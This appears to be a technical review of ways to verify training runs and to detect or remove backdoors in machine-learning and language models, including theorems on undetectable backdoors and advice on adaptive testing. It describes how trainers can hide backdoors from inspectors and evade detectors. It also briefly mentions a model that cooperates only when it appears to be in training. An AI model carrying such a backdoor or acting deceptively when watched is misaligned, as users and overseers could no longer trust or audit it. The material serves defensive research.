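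A client who can't train models could ask other companies to repeat parts of the run. In Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, the client hires one cloud provider for the whole run and also sends some segments to several others. Honest providers return similar models. A provider planting a backdoor has to teach its model something extra, so that model should differ from theirs. The client compares how the returned models behave on a set of reference inputs, and flags the main provider if its model lies outside the tightest cluster. In image-classification tests where half of the providers planted backdoors, the method identified 99.6% of the malicious ones.

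The method requires enough honest providers and assumes that the dishonest ones neither cooperate nor plant the same backdoor. If one altered step were enough to plant a backdoor, the chance of catching it would be mk/T, where m is the number of repeated segments, k is the number of steps in each, and T is the total number of steps. For a run of 45 segments, repeating nine gives a 20% chance of catching it in this worst case. If two additional providers each repeat those nine segments, training costs 40% more. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues point out that a real attacker would usually have to reinforce the backdoor over many steps, because later training tends to erase it.

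### Committing to the data and their order

Proof-of-learning only has to stop cheats who want to spend less on computing than the original trainer did. But a regulator may face a developer who is willing to spend whatever it takes to hide what a model was trained on. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) address this harder problem, which they call proof-of-training-data, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*.

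In their protocol, the trainer may not choose the initial weights or the order of the examples freely. Both follow from a random seed, which the trainer computes from the dataset itself:

$$s=H\big(H(d_1)\circ H(d_2)\circ\cdots\circ H(d_a)\circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

Here d₁ to d_a are the training examples, H is a cryptographic hash function and ∘ joins its outputs end to end. The trainer picks the short number s_rand, so that several experiments can use the same data. A publicly known generator turns s into the initial weights and the order of the data. It also determines which examples the trainer must hold out of training for later comparison.

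Changing a single character in one example produces a different seed and an unrelated order. A trainer who wants to declare a different dataset after training would have to find one whose seed produces an order that fits the checkpoints. The only known way is trial and error, which would take far too long. Requiring the trainer to follow the seed also blocks one way to plant a backdoor. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues note that an attacker can plant one merely by reordering clean examples.

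### Testing whether the model has seen an example

The seed determines the order in which the trainer should have used the data, so the verifier next has to check that the trainer did use them in that order. Repeating every segment would cost as much as the original training. Choi and colleagues found a much cheaper check in the way language models overfit to what they have just read. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they measure

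$$M(d,W)=\mathbb E_{d'\in D_v}\big[L(d',W)\big]-L(d,W)$$

where L is the loss, which is high when the model predicts a text badly, and D_v is the set of held-out examples. Suppose that a model has a loss of 3.30 on both held-out text and the examples of the next segment. After training on that segment, its loss might be 3.28 on held-out text and 3.20 on the segment's examples. M has then risen from 0 to 0.08. General progress improves both losses, so the difference between them isolates what the model retained from those particular examples.

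The effect is largest at the checkpoint immediately after the segment and then fades. Choi and colleagues observed it in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model that they trained for 18,000 steps, and in published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. It was clearer in larger models. It weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low, but remained visible in the largest model.

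To test the recorded order, the verifier draws examples from a segment and counts how many show a bigger rise in M than the median for the whole training set. If the order is false, about half should exceed the median, and the probability that 65 or more out of 100 do so by chance is about 0.2%.

A similar test estimates how much of a segment the trainer skipped. The verifier finds the rise in M below which the lowest 10% of held-out examples fall, and counts how many of the segment's examples fall below it too. Suppose that only 1% do when the model has seen them all. If the trainer secretly skipped half of the segment, the skipped examples would behave like held-out ones, and the share would be

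$$0.5\times1\%+0.5\times10\%=5.5\%$$

Dividing this by the 10% for held-out examples gives 0.55, a slight overestimate of the share that the trainer skipped. The verifier can treat the result as an upper limit and repeat any segment where it is too high.

### Which false records the tests exposed

Choi and colleagues produced several kinds of false record and applied their checks to them, mostly with GPT-2.

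| What was false | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| The record joined the checkpoints of two different runs | An abnormally large change in the weights, and no trace of earlier data after the join |
| Some checkpoints did not come from training | No overfitting to the declared examples |
| The trainer used fewer examples than declared | The estimate of skipped examples, which separated complete segments even from those with 5% missing |
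| The trainer also used undeclared examples | Repeating the segment, but not the overfitting test |

The overfitting test can't detect undeclared examples because the verifier can only test examples that appear in the record. In these experiments, the researchers added either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more text of a different kind (computer code) to one segment. Both additions made the weights change noticeably more than in neighbouring segments, so the verifier knew which segment to check. Repeating that segment confirmed the discrepancy. If undeclared data were spread over much of the run, a few randomly chosen segments would probably include some of it, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks would miss a modest amount added to a small number of segments.

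The tests based on loss take about 1.3% of the compute used in the original training run. The verifier samples 1% of the data, and the tests need four loss calculations for each sampled example, each taking about a third as much compute as a training step on the same example (4 × 0.01 / 3 ≈ 1.3%). This figure does not include the compute needed to repeat segments of the run. GPT-2's record had 18 segments, so repeating just one would add more than 5%.

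The researchers call their protocol a set of heuristics and offer no proof that it is secure. They say it can't yet detect backdoors that an attacker plants with a few extra training examples or small direct changes to the weights. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data and nobody can fix the order of the data beforehand. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning in the post-training of language models, so for many current models the protocol would verify only part of the training.

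### Verified training at a larger scale

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, object that a model can overfit to all the declared data and still have learned from undeclared data. Their system records every update during training. A program on the trainer's machines summarises each weight matrix θ by multiplying it by a fixed, narrow matrix Q with orthonormal columns. It hashes the product θQ and adds the hash to a signed chain, along with hashes of the batch and the optimiser's internal state. The weights after one update must have the same summary as the weights before the next, which makes it hard to insert an undeclared update between them.

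The product contains far fewer numbers than the matrix, so some changes to the weights would leave the product unchanged. Liu and Sharma prove that such changes can't be confined to a few weights. They also tried to train a model with 100 million parameters to behave differently while keeping its summary unchanged, but every altered version they report was detectable from its summary.

The program then repeats a random 1% of the updates and checks whether the declared data and settings produce the recorded result. For a language model with 2 billion parameters, the whole system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. It detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time at the poisoning rates that earlier research found effective. The overfitting test of Choi and colleagues did not reliably detect additions.

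In these tests, the undeclared data were spread evenly over the run. If the trainer altered j updates and the program repeats 1% of all updates, the chance of detection is

$$1-0.99^{\,j}$$

The chance of detecting the tampering is about 95% if 300 updates were altered and 10% if ten were. A verifier worried about small additions would need to demand that a larger share of updates be repeated, and accept slower training.

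The faster version of the system runs a program on the trainer's own machines. It also assumes that disguising the program's code will stop the trainer from extracting its secret keys or changing what it does. If the trainer did either, the certificate would be worthless. Liu and Sharma describe an alternative that relies on cryptographic proofs instead of disguised code, but their performance figures come from the faster version.

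### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would let a trainer show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data or weights. The trainer first publishes commitments, short values that fix the inputs without disclosing them. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the commitments cover the dataset, the initial weights, the settings and, where the sampling of examples is public, the random seed. The trainer then proves that the committed inputs lead to the finished model.

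The obstacle is the computing time a proof requires. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as substantially harder to prove than a model's answers, because it is long, partly random and involves far more calculation. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), an earlier system called Kaizen needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of a small image classifier. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about 102 days.

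Some newer systems certify the outcome of training instead of every step. As *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains, such a proof can show that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor, and the computation it requires doesn't grow with the length of the run. *zkLLMPoT*, which produces such proofs for language models, reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds. But for an inspector looking for a backdoor, a proof of the outcome is little more useful than an ordinary benchmark result.

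### A truthful record of poisoned training

All of these methods test whether a record is true. A developer who has unknowingly collected planted documents will declare them along with everything else, and a verifier who repeats the training will get the same weights, including the backdoor. Hiring several cloud providers wouldn't help either, since the honest ones would all train on the client's data and return similar models with the same backdoor.

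If a malicious trainer adds poisoned documents without declaring them, the omission may be too small to notice. At 1,000 tokens each, the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would contain 250,000 tokens. The smaller of the two additions that Choi and colleagues tested on GPT-2 contained about 25 million tokens in one segment, roughly a hundred times as many. If the verifier can't repeat the training exactly, it also has to tolerate small rounding differences, and it can't detect documents whose effect falls within that tolerance. With exact repetition, any undeclared document that changed the weights would change their hash, but the verifier still has to repeat the segment that contains the document.

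A verifier concerned about backdoors therefore has to examine the data as well as the record. Choi and colleagues list finding backdoors, by auditing the data or the code, as a possible use of a verified record. The record guarantees that the auditor is examining the data used in training. Reading a random sample of it won't be enough. If a corpus of 300 million documents contains 250 planted ones, a sample of 10,000 has a less than 1% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need a sample of about 3.6 million documents and would then have to recognise the planted one. Grouping examples by their activations is unlikely to reveal so few documents.

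The auditor could check where the training documents came from, who could edit them, and whether rare strings recur across unrelated sources. The code that selects and filters the data needs the same scrutiny, because anyone who controls it can let chosen documents through. If training began from an existing model, that model needs its own record and data audit. The verifier must also confirm that the last checkpoint in the record is the model in use. If the deployed weights are available, comparing hashes is enough.

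Developers may refuse to show their data to outsiders. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to the training data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later request particular computations on the data, which could include a search for recurring strings, without receiving the data.

A verified record also becomes more useful once somebody discovers a planted document. Liu and Sharma's system stores hashes that let a verifier check whether a given text was in the training data, so any developer with such a record could find out whether their model had trained on the document. However, the hashes match only exact text, so the search would miss a reworded copy.

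## What inspection of a finished model cannot rule out

An inspector who has no reliable training record and finds nothing suspicious in the weights can't tell whether the model is clean or the search was inadequate. Better methods would settle some of these cases. But cryptographers have proved that, for certain kinds of model, a dishonest trainer can make a backdoored model that no practical method can distinguish from an honestly trained one.

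### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of training a classifier. The honest procedure returns only the classifier, while the dishonest one also returns a secret key that lets its holder slightly change any input so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves loans. The company could then sell applicants advice on how to guarantee approval by slightly changing the amount they request.

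An inspector receives a classifier from one of the two procedures and outputs 1 to flag it. The backdoor is undetectable if every inspector A with realistic computing power satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big|\le \text{negl}(n)$$

Here h is the honest classifier, h̃ is the backdoored one, and n is a security parameter, much like key length in encryption. The bound negl(n) shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as n grows. "Realistic" means the inspector's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An inspector who wrongly flags 5% of honest classifiers would also flag about 5% of backdoored ones, so a flag would carry no information.

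The result for inspectors with only query access uses a backdoor that works like a digital signature. Anyone can check a signature but only the signer can produce it, and likewise the model can detect triggers that only the attacker can produce. The result applies to any classifier and assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

Even an inspector who can query both the original model and the backdoored one can't find an input on which they differ. Query-based fingerprints would therefore miss the backdoor, although a hash of the weights would catch it. Collecting triggered inputs doesn't help an inspector make new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the mechanism from someone who reads the weights, so such an inspector might notice it but still couldn't reconstruct a trigger.

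Their results for inspectors who hold the weights are stronger but cover far fewer models. One concerns random Fourier features, a training method that produces classifiers of the form

$$h(x)=\text{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The trainer draws the numbers g_i and b_i at random, never changes them, and learns only the weights w_i. A dishonest trainer can tamper with the random numbers and otherwise follow this method exactly, using the client's own data. An inspector could tell the tampered numbers from genuine ones only by solving hard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which are also the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A second result covers networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. It assumes that nobody can efficiently detect a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of otherwise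 random data, a problem known as sparse principal component analysis. Spectral signatures would fail in both cases unless computing them also solved the underlying problem.

These proofs depend on knowing what clean weights look like. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that a known random distribution provides that standard for weights drawn from it, but that nobody can write down the distribution of a pretrained model's weights. The 2022 results also included no experiments on any real architecture.

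### Deeper networks and language models

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) describe another limitation of the lattice-based result in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. The backdoor is undetectable, but it gives its owner no special advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find more powerful manipulations of the input than the key provides.

Their own result does give the trainer, who holds a key, an advantage in networks of any depth that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs into m numbers, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The key lets the trainer change an input substantially while leaving the output almost the same, so a classifier could miss something it should report. Under standard cryptographic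 assumptions, the trainer's advantage over anyone without the key grows roughly as 2^(n/m).

The backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector with unlimited computing power, but the guarantee is not absolute. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most

$$\sqrt{m/n}$$

With 100-fold compression, the limit on the gap between detection rates is 0.1, which would allow a check that flags 5% of honest models and 15% of backdoored ones. Reducing the limit to 0.01 would take 10,000-fold compression. An inspector with unlimited computing power could also search for pairs of inputs that the model confuses, but finding one would not show that anyone had planted it, because honest models of this type contain such pairs too. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest trainer could use the same kind of secret to prove authorship of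 a model, since a verifier needs only two queries to check it.

For language models, the available theorem relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for rewriting programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was the original. Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as far from practical. The theorem also requires the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits, which ordinary language models don't. It therefore doesn't establish that someone could hide a backdoor perfectly in the kind of model people download. Other recent work extends the idea to pretrained image classifiers, where the claim of undetectability depends on computational assumptions or experiments.

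### Detection as a hypothesis test

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) gives another argument against a universal detector, one that doesn't depend on cryptography. In its setup, a coin toss decides whether a model's training data is clean or partly poisoned, and the detector has to tell which from the trained model and some clean examples. The detector's error rate is the average of its false positive rate and the share of backdoored models it misses, so guessing gives one half.

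They then make the task easier by giving the detector the training set itself and exact knowledge of how clean data is distributed. They also require poisoned examples to come from a very different distribution, with a total variation distance of at least 1 − β from the clean one. (This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common.) If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack that reduces it to guessing. If there are |X| possible examples, an error rate of α requires a training set of size

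$$N\ge\frac{\ln 2\alpha}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\alpha)^2}{4}+(\beta|X|-1)\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

Suppose clean examples are equally likely to be any of a trillion possibilities, and the attacker draws poisoned ones from a secret thousandth of them. The two distributions are almost entirely different, but a small poisoned sample looks like any other random selection. The poisoning becomes detectable only when examples repeat more often than clean ones would. By the formula, a detector needs at least about 40,000 examples to reach an error rate of 10%.

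Pichler and colleagues calculated the minimum for several standard datasets, again with an error rate of 10% and a β of 0.001.

| Dataset | Possible examples | Minimum size of training set |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | about 10⁶ | 10 |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | about 10¹³ | 10⁵ |
| Adult (census records) | about 10²² | 10⁹ |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ | 10⁹⁴² |
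| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | about 10⁷³⁹⁸ | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, far too few for universal detection. But the calculation counts every arrangement of pixels as a possible image, and almost all of them are noise that no dataset would contain. The worst-case attack also only has to draw its examples from a different distribution, even if they would teach a model nothing harmful. An attack that defeats one detector may be easy to catch with another. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the data or the attack, and they accept that such detectors can work.

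*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without information about the structure of the data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature. If many photographs labelled "speed limit" contain a yellow sticker, nobody can tell from the images alone whether an attacker added it or one town puts stickers on its signs. Existing defences therefore rely on assumptions, often unstated, such as latent separability. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and derive a detection method with a guarantee that doesn't cover an attacker who uses a weaker feature.

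### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A monitor that sees a particular input has an easier task than an inspector who must judge the model in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the monitor's task as a game. The attacker picks a function f from a class F and then receives a randomly chosen trigger. The attacker replaces f with another function from F that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

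If computing time is unlimited, the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta\big(\text{VC}(F)\,\varepsilon\big)\Big)$$

The VC dimension, VC(F), measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. For straight lines that divide a plane in two, it is 3. Θ means "proportional to, within constant factors".

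The defender labels random inputs with the received function, learns a fresh function from them, and compares the two on the suspicious input. The altered function rarely differs from the original, so the labels probably include none of the altered answers, and the fresh function should behave like the original. The defender repeats this several times and takes a majority vote. With a VC dimension of 10 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, each vote uses about 200,000 random inputs. With enough votes, the chance of error is provably at most about 0.015%. For a network with a VC dimension in the billions, the guarantee would apply only to backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

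The learning step may also take too long. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient learning method does. They also prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all circuits of moderate (polynomial) size. Neural networks can reproduce any such circuit, so under those assumptions no efficient defence can cover all networks. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, although a trained network may be hard to interpret in a looser sense.

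A defender can sometimes detect a backdoor trigger in a decision tree without learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and ends at a leaf that holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf 20 questions deep receives about one in a million of them. Suppose that a backdoor affects at most one input in a trillion, or about one in 2⁴⁰. The trigger reaches one leaf in the original tree and one in the altered tree, and the depths of these two leaves must add up to at least 40. In a tree without a backdoor that has 1,000 leaves, fewer than 0.1% of random inputs reach a leaf 20 or more questions deep. The trigger was also chosen at random, so it almost certainly reached a shallower leaf in the original tree and must reach a deeper one in the altered tree. A monitor can therefore flag any input that reaches a leaf at least 20 questions deep, which requires evaluating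 the tree only once.

All of these guarantees require the trigger to be chosen at random. Attackers normally choose their own, and Christiano and colleagues note that an attacker who can do so could easily insert an undetectable backdoor. They have a similar reservation about the problem that motivated their work, a model that learns to cooperate only when it appears to be in training, because that model's trigger would not be random either.

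### Poisoned data can't carry a cryptographic secret

All of these hidden backdoors require a trainer who tampers with the weights, the random numbers or the function itself, which someone who only plants text on the web can't do. Goldwasser and colleagues thought poisoned data would probably fail to produce an undetectable backdoor, and cited the spectral methods as a reason.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit for attackers who influence training only through the labels or responses attached to examples. Let V be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. The attacker supplies examples labelled according to V, and training produces a model that responds to new triggers as well. The model has therefore learned V from examples. An inspector with equally many labelled examples could repeat the procedure and obtain a copy h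 that recognises the same triggers, with an error of at most

$$\Pr[h(x)\ne V(x)]\le\varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0]$$

where ε₁ is the share of triggers on which the attacker's backdoor fails and ε₀ is its false trigger rate. If these are 5% and 1%, and half of the inputs contain triggers, the copy is wrong on at most 3% of inputs. Conversely, if V is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way either.

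Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules of the same form that each depended on a secret key. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded for the rule whose key was a single position, and both stayed at chance for the rule that could be recovered only by solving a hard cryptographic problem. Kaneko also tested backdoors from earlier research, triggered by sentence structure, writing style or word statistics, and found no case in which the attack worked but reconstruction failed.

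This result is of limited use for detection because the inspector needs a representative set of triggered inputs. The weights don't provide such a set, and anyone who has one already knows that the backdoor exists. Kaneko states that the theorem concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor or finding a first trigger. The theorem also excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised using a secret key.

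### Defences that the theorems leave open

Despite the theorems, a verifier can still repeat the training, but it has to control the random numbers. If the trainer tampered with them, repeating the run with the recorded numbers would reproduce the backdoor. Proof-of-learning tests whether the initial weights look random, and cryptographically disguised numbers would pass that test. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them jointly, as long as at least one server is honest. Choi and colleagues' protocol derives the initial weights from a hash of the dataset, which would also leave a trainer little room to tamper.

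Inspectors can also still compare a model with trusted weights. The theorems show that a backdoored model can look like one an honest trainer might have produced, but not that it can match the hash of a particular approved file.

Further training is less dependable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can convert any network into a slightly larger one that behaves identically and that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged. A user who tried to fine-tune such a network would at least notice that it had not changed. Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse smoothing, in which the user adds random noise to an input several times and averages the network's answers. This neutralises a backdoor if the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger change.

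Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor with a guarantee and without finding it. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo n (keeping only the remainder after division by n) and gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random number u and computes

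$$x+y=(x+u)+(y-u)$$

with the program doing each step. To add 30 and 50 modulo 100 with u = 81, the user asks for 30 + 81, which is 11, then for 50 − 81, which is 69, and finally for 11 + 69, which is 80. An attacker who had corrupted the answer to 30 + 50 would gain nothing, because the user never asks that question. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

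This idea extends to models whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. In the linear case, the user queries the model at two random points on a line through the input of interest, extrapolates from the two answers to that input, and takes the median over many repetitions. Each random point, taken alone, is distributed like an ordinary input, so it rarely falls where the attacker has changed the answers. The method needs no new training data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input variables, but it magnifies small errors. With 1,000 variables, guaranteeing an answer within 1 unit requires the supplied model to be accurate to 1/20,000 of a unit on most inputs.

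Another version produces an entire clean model when a few simple patterns account for the correct answers, as in a shallow decision tree. In every version, the user doesn't have to trust the supplied model, only to check its average accuracy on a sample. But the true relationship between inputs and answers must have the assumed form, and the user must know how the inputs are distributed. Nobody has shown that the text a language model handles meets such conditions. Huang and colleagues' method removes backdoors from a language model without identifying the trigger, but it is supported by experiments, not a proof.

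### What a fair adaptive test would report

Most attackers will be less capable than the trainers in these theorems, but they may still evade a particular check. Adaptive adversaries have defeated activation-based checks in practice. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that researchers can compare detectors only on a given class of backdoors.

The usual confidence interval for a detection rate is valid only if future compromised models resemble a random sample of the tested ones, but attackers don't choose their methods at random. Suppose a check is tested on ten equally large groups of attacks, and it catches every model in nine groups and none in the tenth. Its published detection rate is 90%, but the rate is zero against an attacker who has read the results and picks an attack from the tenth group. Test results should therefore include the detection rate for each attack and show the lowest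 one prominently.

Repeated attempts can lower the rate further. Microsoft's scanner missed five of 41 models that had the same trigger and response, so some variation in training was apparently enough to change the outcome. If a check caught 90% of such models and its misses were independent, at least one of 20 would pass with a probability of

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx88\%$$

This figure, not the 10% miss rate, applies to an attacker who could run the check before releasing a model. Test reports should state whether the simulated attacker could run the check, how many attempts it was allowed, whether it controlled only some data or the whole training run, and how much computing time it had.

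Pichler and colleagues argue that the attacker should be able to adapt to the defence, but the defender should not be able to adapt to the attack. Researchers would therefore have to finalise the detector and its thresholds before anyone designs the attacks. Tuning the detector on the same attacks used to test it gives the defender the advantage of adapting last, which a real attacker would have. If a check has several known weaknesses, the test should include an attacker who exploits them together.

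An attacker must pass the check while keeping the backdoor working. The defence-aware test of activation matching measured both. Readers need both results, because the ranking of the telltale prompts alone would hide the backdoor's loss of success, and that loss alone would make the defence look secure. The model's performance on ordinary tasks also matters, since users would probably reject a noticeably worse model.

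Detection rates also mean little without false positive rates. Pichler and colleagues found that almost all studies of defences test only backdoored models. A fair test would include clean models and control models, and judge them at the same threshold used against the adaptive attacks. If the attackers fail, the report should describe what they tried and for how long, because a short or unskilled attempt is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.
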